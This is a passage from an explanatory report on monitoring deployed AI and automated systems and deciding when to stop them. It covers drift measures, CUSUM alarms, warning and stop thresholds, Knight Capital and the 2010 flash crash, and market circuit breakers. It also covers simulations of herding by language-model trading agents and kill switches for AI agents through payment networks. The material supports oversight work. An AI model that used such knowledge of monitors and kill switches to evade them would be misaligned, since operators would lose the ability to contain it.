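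| Signal | When it appears | How well it predicts harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of monitoring | At once, if someone checks for it | Not by itself, but harm can go unseen until monitoring returns |
| Security alert | Often before any harm | Well, once staff confirm an attack |
| Shift in input data | Minutes to days | Poorly |
| Low confidence | Minutes to days | Poorly, because a faulty model can be confidently wrong |
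| Change in the mix of outputs | Hours to days | Fairly well |
| Human overrides | Hours to weeks | Fairly well, if reviewers really check |
| Near misses | Days | Well for severe harm, but staff report few of them |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Well, but many victims never complain |
| Differences between groups | Days for outputs, longer for errors | Well for unfair treatment |
| Confirmed errors | Days to more than a year | Directly |

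Loss of monitoring comes first because the other nine signals can't be detected without it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself. The weekly number of runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, the description of a type of scan had changed, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. A hospital that tracked only errors would have seen no problem, because an algorithm that processes nothing makes no errors. A missing measurement should therefore be a trigger by itself.

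The same team found that a running average can hide a trend. One algorithm's monthly rate of technical failures rose through much of 2024 while its running average stayed below 5%. Staff had reported many of the failures, but each looked unique. Only the annual review showed that most came from a new kind of CT scanner, whose images were too large.

A change in the mix of outputs is a useful warning signal because a hospital can detect it without knowing the right answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a change of mammography machine doubled the share of women the AI recalled for further tests. A hospital can see such a shift within days, long before it knows which women have cancer.

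Overrides are harder to interpret. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. At one trust, the odds that a reader accepted the AI's output rose by about 8% with each session. Without the true diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it.

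Differences between groups can reveal harm that doesn't show up in a total. In a fraud-screening example in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the total cost of errors barely changed, even though wrongful declines rose from 11.2% to 25.4% of legitimate transactions in one customer segment and fell from 11.2% to 5.3% in another.

### Drift measures and their cut-offs

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's data or in the relationship between its inputs and the right answers. Banks often measure drift in inputs with the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort an input into groups and compare each group's current share, *P*, with its share when the model was built, *q*:

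$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_j (P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, trace the usual cut-offs to a credit-scoring textbook by Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

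Suppose foreign payments rise from 10% to 20% of the bank's total during the holidays. The PSI is 0.1 × ln 2 − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.08, so by the rule of thumb the shift is not substantial, although foreign payments have doubled. If they triple, the PSI is 0.27, which counts as substantial even if the model handles every payment correctly. And if a bad software update caused the wrong blocks, the inputs, and therefore the PSI, may not change at all.

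The cut-offs also don't adjust for sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which each day's data came from the same population as the reference data, so every alarm was false. With a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on an average of only 1.6 days when each had 200. Random variation explains most of this. With ten groups and 50 records, it alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, and Singh's data had 14 inputs, each of which could exceed the cut-off.

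Formal statistical tests take sample size into account, but at a large bank they can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, although hardly any lender would care. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that the PSI can also raise a false alarm when a shift in one small group dominates it.

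Even a real shift in inputs may do no harm. In the loan data that *CredWise* (2026) examines, the PSI for the share of their credit limit that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. The paper rightly does not conclude from this that the model had become worse. More generally, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that engineers use input drift as a proxy for lost performance even though the two are only weakly correlated.

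Missing a real failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulated survey data on mental health and gradually weakened the link between one answer and whether a person sought treatment. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors of the input data did not reliably raise an alarm, because the inputs looked the same as before.

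Regulators have not supplied better numbers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of an algorithm for US veterans, suggests that regulators' guidelines could define acceptable drift. For now, it is reasonable to investigate a system when it crosses a drift cut-off, but that is a poor reason to stop it.

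### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed. A *missed alarm* is a change that triggers no alarm. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of checks, between the change and the alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay and causes more missed alarms. In the fraud-screening example, raising the threshold by one step increased the average delay from 18 to 35 batches of transactions. Raising it another step caused the monitor to miss one drift in five.

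False alarms take up staff time and can also lead to what Singh describes as *alarm fatigue*, in which engineers begin to ignore alerts or turn them off. But an organisation that requires strong evidence has to wait for it. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, a detector based on forecast errors caught 92% of drifts but took 12 days to do so.

An organisation can state its tolerance for false alarms as a minimum average time between them, a maximum probability of one within a set period, or a maximum probability of one ever (*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, 2026). Luis and colleagues accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm on each chart over their study. They ran separate charts for every medical finding, for two AI products, and for both rises and falls, so some of the four drifts they reported may be false alarms.

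### The CUSUM test on wrong blocks

The cumulative sum test, or *CUSUM*, adds up evidence from one check to the next. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, this makes it good at finding small, lasting changes, which methods that use only recent data tend to miss. The bank can use it to detect when the share of payments wrongly blocked rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

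1. The bank takes a payment at random and finds out whether the model wrongly blocked it. It needs to ask the customer only if the model blocked the payment.
2. It gives the payment a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is with the fault than without it. A wrong block scores ln(0.006/0.001) = 1.79. Any other result scores ln(0.994/0.999) = −0.00502.
3. It adds the score to a running total, *G*, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero:

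$$G_n=\max(0,\;G_{n-1}+\text{score}_n)$$

4. It raises the alarm when *G* reaches the threshold, *h* = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

One wrong block cancels out 357 payments without one. In normal times there is one wrong block in every 1,000 payments, so the total keeps returning to zero. With the fault there is one in every 167, and the total climbs. The average score per payment is then

$$0.006\times1.79-0.994\times0.00502\approx0.00576,$$

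and the total reaches the threshold after about 13.8/0.00576 ≈ 2,400 checked payments, of which about 14 are wrong blocks. This ignores two small corrections that nearly cancel: the last wrong block usually carries the total past the threshold, and the reset to zero gives the total a slight head start.

A betting game explains the rate of false alarms. Before every check, a new gambler stakes $1 on the fault having just begun. A wrong block multiplies the money of everyone in the game by 6, and any other result multiplies it by 0.994/0.999, a loss of about 0.5%. If there is no fault, the bets are fair, because

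$$0.001\times6+0.999\times\frac{0.994}{0.999}=1.$$

On average, then, the gamblers together hold exactly as much as they have staked, which is $1 per check. Whenever *G* is above zero, it is the logarithm of what the richest gambler holds. At the alarm, therefore, one gambler has at least $1 million. If *T* is the number of checks before a false alarm,

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\mathbb{E}[\text{combined holdings at the alarm}]\ge 1{,}000{,}000.$$

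*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves this bound in general form. It credits the CUSUM test to Page (1954) and the proof that it is optimal to Moustakides (1986), who showed that no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. For errors as rare as the bank's, the bound is very conservative. Hundreds of gamblers joined at about the same time as the richest one and hold nearly as much money, so the true average time between false alarms is probably several hundred million checks.

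If the bank follows up a random 1% of its 2 million daily payments, 2,400 checks take about three hours, plus the time customers take to reply. The guaranteed million checks take 50 days. Raising the threshold to ln(100,000,000) makes the guarantee a hundred times longer but the delay only a third longer, at about 3,200 checks. Extra protection against false alarms therefore adds fairly little delay.

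These results assume that the bank knows the normal rate. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a CUSUM monitor calibrated on too little data gave more false alarms than its formula predicted. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUM to detect growing differences between groups of simulated patients. It caught 40 of 48 shifts but also gave 27 false alarms. The false alarms depended much more on which simulated patients were being monitored than on the disease, so a threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another.

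The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A customer who tries a card eight times at one faulty terminal would produce a score of 14.3 and could set off the alarm alone, so the bank should count those attempts as one. If wrong blocks rise only to 0.25%, the alarm may not come for a very long time because the average score remains negative. To catch smaller faults, the bank could run a second test with a lower target rate.

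Testing each group separately helps more. The wrong-block rate for foreign payments alone rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, and a test designed for that change needs only about 90 foreign payments to detect it. If the groups don't overlap, the guarantee of a million checks still covers all the tests together, because each payment counts in only one test. If every payment counts in ten overlapping groups, the guarantee falls to 100,000.

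Whatever the grouping, the alarm is evidence that the error rate has risen. Whether to stop the model still depends on the cost comparison.

### Failures too rare to count

Suppose a hospital's prescribing system normally recommends a lethal dose once in 10 million prescriptions, and a fault makes this ten times as likely. Each lethal dose adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the running total. With the same threshold, the alarm comes after about 10 million prescriptions, when the system has recommended about ten lethal doses. The hospital would also need about 3 million prescriptions without a lethal dose to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

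Severe failures therefore need triggers based on single events, such as one recommendation above an absolute maximum dose or one confirmed intrusion into the system. Near misses should count as well, because a system that recommends a lethal dose has failed in the same way whether or not a pharmacist catches it. One event doesn't establish that the failure rate has risen, but stopping is still justified because a pause to investigate usually does far less harm than a death.

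Such a trigger works only if someone sees the event. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that when AI reports scans without a radiologist, the usual checks on errors disappear, and staff report too few incidents involving medical devices to make up for this. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI labelled normal.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

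Confirmed errors are the best signal, but they can come too late to be useful. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default in the next 12 months. It expects five defaults, but can't check that prediction until the year is over. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where the true outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

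Lafrance and colleagues measured how delayed outcomes affect an alarm that goes off when precision drops by more than five percentage points. With immediate outcomes, the alarm went off about ten days into the simulation. When outcomes arrived a week late, it went off at about 17 days. When they arrived a month late, it didn't go off during the 33 days simulated. A lender can shorten the wait by watching for missed first payments, which are a weaker sign of trouble than a default but appear within weeks.

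Some outcomes can't be observed. For example, a refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the bank never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Suppose a data supplier changes a format and the credit model begins to overestimate everyone's risk. The bank now lends only to its safest applicants, and defaults fall from 5% to 3%. The model seems to have improved because the bank judges it by the default rate, but it is turning away hundreds of people who would have repaid.

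The bank can find these errors by approving a small random share of applicants the model would refuse. This costs money, and a loan that someone can't repay also harms the borrower, so the bank should keep the loans small and exclude the riskiest applicants. A cheaper method is to have experienced staff assess a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's score. That would reveal a format error quickly, but not a mistake that both the staff and the model make.

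A monitor can also miss a fault if it keeps updating the data it treats as normal. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* notes that if the reference period moves forward with time, it eventually contains only data from after the change. The reference data then match the current data, and a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may miss the change permanently. The bank should keep at least one fixed reference from a period when it knows the model worked.

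### Two thresholds

Many organisations set a lower threshold for a warning and a higher one for a stop. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends this for hospital laboratories, with temporary suspension when safety is threatened. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a monitor that alerts people when accuracy falls past a soft threshold and retrains the model only once there is enough evidence. The alert also makes the monitor more sensitive for a time. A lower threshold for warnings is sensible because a warning causes little disruption, so weak evidence is enough to trigger one.

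The choice of threshold values still needs to be justified. *AEGIS*, a governance system for medical AI, gives a model conditional approval and closer monitoring when its drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70. In its test on a sepsis model, moving the lower limit anywhere between 0.25 and 0.40 changed no decisions, so the test gives little reason to prefer 0.30 to other values in that range.

Setting separate thresholds for turning a system off and turning it back on stops it from switching repeatedly. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 foreign payments a day, switches to the rules whenever the model wrongly blocks more than 1.3% of them, and returns to the model whenever the figure is lower. If the model's true rate is exactly 1.3%, chance alone will put the reading above 1.3% on about four days in ten, and the bank will switch roughly every second day. If the bank returns to the model only when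 the reading is 0.5% or less, chance will bring the model back on about one day in a hundred. The bank has to let the model score payments in the background to take these readings while it is off.

The gap between the two thresholds should be wider when switching is expensive or the measurement is noisy. But if the gap is too wide, a repaired model may stay off for weeks while the rules let more fraud through.

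### Whether a machine or a person should act

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions. Their study for NIST drew on three workshops and 87 papers. A simple comparison settles many cases, though. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss from each hour of waiting, *t* the hours before a person can respond, and *F* the cost of a needless stop. An automatic stop is better when

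$$p\,L\,t>(1-p)\,F.$$

Each day's delay in moving foreign payments to the rules costs the bank $114,000, or $4,750 an hour. If 90% of alarms are genuine and an analyst can respond in half an hour, the expected cost of waiting is about $2,100. If a needless switch costs $300,000, the expected cost of switching automatically is $30,000, so the analyst should decide. If the bank has prepared its rules and a needless switch costs only $20,000, the two expected costs are almost equal. If the alarm goes off on a holiday night and nobody will respond for eight hours, waiting costs about $34,000, and the automatic switch is better even if a needless one costs $300,000. When losses mount as fast as Knight Capital's, at almost $10 million a minute, there is no time to confer before acting.

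The result depends heavily on *p*. If the bank has two real faults and seven false alarms a year, only 22% of alarms are genuine, and the analyst should make the decision even if that takes eight hours and switching costs $20,000. A general figure for how often models fail cannot replace the bank's own record. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses a well-known finding that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, and cautions that this does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

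An organisation can also divide the response between software and a person. The bank's software could move foreign payments to the rules at once and call an analyst, who decides whether to extend the stop or reverse it. The analyst needs more than the alarm to decide, since one person rarely sees both individual cases and the overall pattern. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches for drift across many cases.

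## Stopping trading and payment systems

Automatic stops usually suit stock trading because losses grow quickly and a needless stop does little harm. A faulty program can lose millions of dollars a minute, and the loss is visible at once because every share has a current price. A trader who can't sell for fifteen minutes still owns the shares. Stock markets therefore have older and more exact numerical stop rules than lenders, hospitals or public agencies.

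The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the three main exchanges agreed on rules that restricted computer-driven trades as prices fell and halted all trading if they fell further. These rules apply whether or not a trader uses AI, and the best-documented failure of automated trading involved ordinary software.

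### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault through nine years:

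1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. It left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could now no longer stop when an order was full.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
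4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah use in their formula. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

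Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of this. The unexplained shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have blocked further orders almost at once. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of position, which suggests a loss of roughly $140,000 at the limit, plus any losses from orders already sent.

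Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies at a loss limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control but had not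 applied one to the router.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on access to markets.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) estimates that nearly $1 trillion in value briefly disappeared. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. The algorithm tied its selling to trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders raised the volume by passing the contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster. Unlike in the later Knight case, no firm's software had malfunctioned.

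An automatic rule at the futures exchange in Chicago then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's algorithm was still selling. This is good evidence that a very short pause can help when buyers have withdrawn only temporarily. The market-wide halt for shares was not triggered, because it required a fall of 10%. Some shares traded for as little as one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

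### Limits on an order, a firm, a stock and the market

US and EU rules now place controls at several points between a trader's software and the market as a whole.

| Control | Measure | Threshold | Who or what acts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits (US Rule 15c3-5) | Credit or capital in use; price, size and duplication of orders | Set by the broker | Broker's software blocks the order | Orders within the limits continue |
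| Kill function (EU's RTS 6) | None specified | None specified | The trading firm cancels its open orders | The firm decides |
| Single-stock bands (US) | Price against its average over five minutes | 5% for most large stocks, for 15 seconds | The exchanges pause the stock | Auction after five minutes |
| Market-wide halts (US) | S&P 500 index against the previous day's close | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | All US stock exchanges halt | After 15 minutes for the first two; the next trading day after 20% |

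The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, which the SEC did not accept.

RTS 6 is an EU technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm. As Wang and Saxena summarise it, a firm must apply controls to orders before they reach the market and be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, but this requirement does not specify when the firm must cancel them. RTS 6 does specify when to stop for one kind of fault. After a strategy has run a certain number of times in a row, which the firm sets, the software must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.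 Cancelling orders also does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used a kill function after 45 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

The single-stock rule, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price. The band is 5% on either side for most large stocks and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider bands for low-priced stocks and for some stocks near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. The exchange that lists the stock then collects orders and reopens trading at a single price.

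A steady fall can get past this rule because the average falls too. If a stock that was stable starts to lose *r* per cent a minute, then after *t* minutes, for the first five minutes, its price is below the average by about

$$r\,t-\frac{r\,t^2}{10}$$

per cent. The first term is the fall so far, and the second is how far the average has followed it. The gap peaks at 2.5*r* after five minutes, so the stock must lose about 2% a minute to reach a 5% band. A stock that loses 1.5% a minute for six minutes falls by 9% without a pause.

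The market-wide halts are measured from a fixed reference, the previous day's close, so a slow fall triggers them too. The halts at 7% and 13% can each happen once a day and do not apply after 3:25 p.m., while a fall of 20% ends trading for the day whenever it happens. The market-wide halts do not protect a single company's shareholders. If a stock that makes up 1% of the index loses half its value, the index falls by only 0.5%.

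### Whether halts calm a market

Supporters argue that a halt gives brokers time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more collateral. Opponents reply that it traps people who need to sell and keeps prices from reflecting what traders know. Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the limit (the *magnet effect*). *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes this rush to fear of being locked into a position.

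China's market-wide trading halts of January 2016 are the best-known apparent example of halts speeding up a fall. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 and 7 January the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming it was down 7%. The authorities suspended the rule after the second day. In the US, the index triggered the first halt on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the next threshold on any of them. On two of those days it kept falling after the halt and closed about 9.5% and 12% down.

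The spacing of the thresholds probably explains part of the difference. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would leave traders unable to sell until the next day. In the United States, the index had to fall six more percentage points to reach the second threshold, which would have halted trading for only another 15 minutes. But nobody can observe how either market would have behaved without halts, and the bad news might have pushed Chinese prices down by 7% anyway.

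Two studies of daily price limits on individual stocks found instead that trading cooled as a stock approached its limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) and the later study of the cooling-off effect both used detailed trading data for ordinary shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011. The later study found a stronger effect for falls than for rises, but it also cites research on the Tehran exchange that found a magnet effect, in which institutional investors played the larger part. The Chinese results may not apply to market-wide halts. A stock at its daily limit can still trade at that price, and its owner can sell other shares to raise cash, but a market-wide halt blocks both.

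*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used an artificial market in which some traders sell automatically after a loss. Price limits and circuit breakers prevented falls about equally well when they used the same price range and time period. Circuit breakers did better in one case, but the paper limits that result to falls in individual stocks that begin with mistaken orders. It also cites evidence that traders rush to sell when an index nears its limit.

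*Critical Market Crashes* compares countries and finds less support for halts. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers and some of the largest total losses around the 1987 crash. This evidence is weak because it covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a halt cannot prevent a fall that takes several days. Halts seem most useful against mistaken orders and a temporary lack of buyers, and much less useful against bad news that is true.

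### What AI agents change

The existing rules assume that different traders will mostly react differently. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that this may no longer hold if AI agents respond alike to the same events. They could then make a market fall worse even if each agent works as its owner intended. Breeden said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank also told Parliament, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

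Breeden mentioned, as one possible response, controls such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for research and gave no measure or threshold. Seers, reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a possible shift by the Bank towards AI-specific rules.

In an essay on 30 September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote that society should keep the ability to intervene in the most advanced AI models, but that regulation was not the right place to start, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that Bailey wanted rigorous testing first, before and after deployment. The trade publication Central Banking ran the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead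 of regulation*, but in the passages that Dina and Ingham quote, Bailey discusses control over advanced models generally and does not propose a switch for trading.

The Bank's research is at an early stage. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that tests would focus on herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulation, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), compares language-model agents with rule-based software, both acting as portfolio managers, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The announcement gave no results. The project could show which designs lead to herding, but it studies how agents divide money among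 investments, so it may not help much in choosing a threshold for a crash that lasts minutes.

Evidence on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), simulated prices stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But random traders are easy to improve on, and these agents recognised when the price was above or below fair value. Agents that agree on the fair value push the price towards it, but the danger comes when they all react to the same rumour or to a fall in prices.

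### Many agents within their own limits

Wang and Saxena simulated this harder case. They first gave 300 shares to each of three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and asked it to buy, sell or hold in a series of market situations. When the situation included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation, the DeepSeek and Google models always sold, and OpenAI's model sold in 77% of cases. When a model sold, it almost always sold all its shares.

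They then simulated a market for one stock with up to 800 agents that made the same choices. Each agent managed one investor's 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, while other traders bought whenever the price fell below fair value. Wang and Saxena tested a false report, an ordinary large sale by an outside investor, and a crash the size of the one in 2010. The table gives the deepest fall in each run, averaged across repeated runs, for agents that made the DeepSeek model's choices.

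| | False report | Large outside sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, each halted after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, orders frozen after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

None of the existing controls would have identified an offender. Each agent sold a modest number of shares that its investor owned, so a broker would have had no reason to block the order. The single-stock pause did not begin in any of 300 runs with the false report, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. A market-wide halt would not have helped either, since only one stock was falling.

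The timing of the agents' sales caused most of the fall in price. When the outside investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. The 400 agents together held the same number of shares but sold them within about four minutes, and the price fell by more than 9%. When each agent made decisions at its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%. Faster decisions deepened the 2010-sized crash, which reached 35.9% when the agents decided every minute.

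The two controls that worked best stopped the agents without querying the language model. One froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell at a 3% loss instead of halting them, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of selling pushed more agents past the limit. A trading firm's kill switch should therefore not automatically sell the firm's positions.

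The freeze also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 agents using the DeepSeek model 0.6 times on average, and 400 using Google's model 2.4 times. This seems acceptable for avoiding a crash, although a firm could reduce false alarms by requiring a sharper fall before the freeze triggers.

These results come from a simplified market about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. Splitting each sale into smaller orders raised the number of agents needed for a crash. In a market five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that this is roughly 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though those agents would all have to trade the same stock using the same model's decisions.

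The simulation also leaves out a risk of halting AI trading across a whole market, because its buyers of last resort are separate traders whom the controls never stop. If AI agents also did most of the buying in a real market, halting them all would remove buyers as well as sellers, and the price could fall further. In that case, pausing all trading and reopening with an auction would be safer.

Limiting how fast the agents sell in total would address the cause more directly. A broker that held all 400 accounts could release their sales at 12,000 shares a minute, the outside investor's rate, which should keep the fall near 2.6%. But if forty brokers held ten accounts each, each would see only 3,000 shares for sale and have no reason to act. Only an exchange or a supervisor could see the total. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records coordination between different firms'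 agents in a live market. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a similar view among the consortium's members, who come mainly from finance and technology firms. They argued that supervisors should ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can run them safely.

### Why payments are harder to pause

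A trading halt leaves buyers and sellers with what they already had, but a payment halt can leave a pensioner without medicine, an employee without wages, or a firm unable to pay others because it hasn't been paid. Exchanges can also reopen with an auction that clears the waiting orders at one price, while many shoppers will have gone home by the time card payments resume.

If the bank with the faulty fraud model stopped all payments for 15 minutes, as the stock market does with trading, about 20,800 of its 2 million daily payments would fail on average. If each failure costs $15, the same as a wrong block, the halt would cost about $312,000. The fault itself adds $150,000 a day in costs, so the halt would cost about as much as two days of the fault.

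Letting payments through without screening is much cheaper if fraud stays at its average rate. Thieves attempt $1 million of fraud a day, or about $10,400 every 15 minutes. But they would have every reason to wait for a gap in screening, and if they moved a whole day's attempts into it, the bank could lose the full $1 million. Exchanges publish their thresholds so that traders know the rules in advance, but a bank should keep secret any threshold at which it relaxes fraud screening. It should also have fixed screening rules ready to take over immediately.

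A kill switch can also stop more than its operator intends. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record an example from some members, in which shutting off one system delays payments across the financial system. In the speech, Breeden puts more weight on fallbacks for such cases, asking whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022.

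Payment networks could also be used to stop AI agents elsewhere in the economy. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests that withdrawing agents' access to networks such as Visa and SWIFT could act as a kill switch, because an agent that cannot pay can do little at scale. People would keep their access, so this would be a partial disengagement of the payment system. This would work only if the networks could tell agents' payments from people's. According to Breeden, people still carry out most purchases that agents recommend, so cutting agents off would cause little disruption today. It would cause much more once people rely on agents to pay rent or reorder prescriptions.

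## Vehicles and infrastructure that cannot simply be switched off

Shutting down an automated system can be dangerous if nothing takes over its work. A shopper whose card fails can usually pay another way or come back tomorrow, but a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, so it is out of control almost at once if its software shuts down and nothing replaces it. A person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and can become seriously ill within hours if their insulin pump stops. If an electricity grid's controller fails, power stations may stay at their last settings while demand changes, which can cause a blackout.

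A rule for these machines must specify both when to stop and what safe state to reach, and some part of the system has to keep working well enough to reach it. For automated vehicles, the *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, for which a company designs a system and a regulator approves it. Leaving the ODD is one trigger for moving to the *minimal risk condition*, the state the vehicle must reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. This is usually a stop away from traffic. The risk is minimal rather than zero because another driver can still hit a stationary car.

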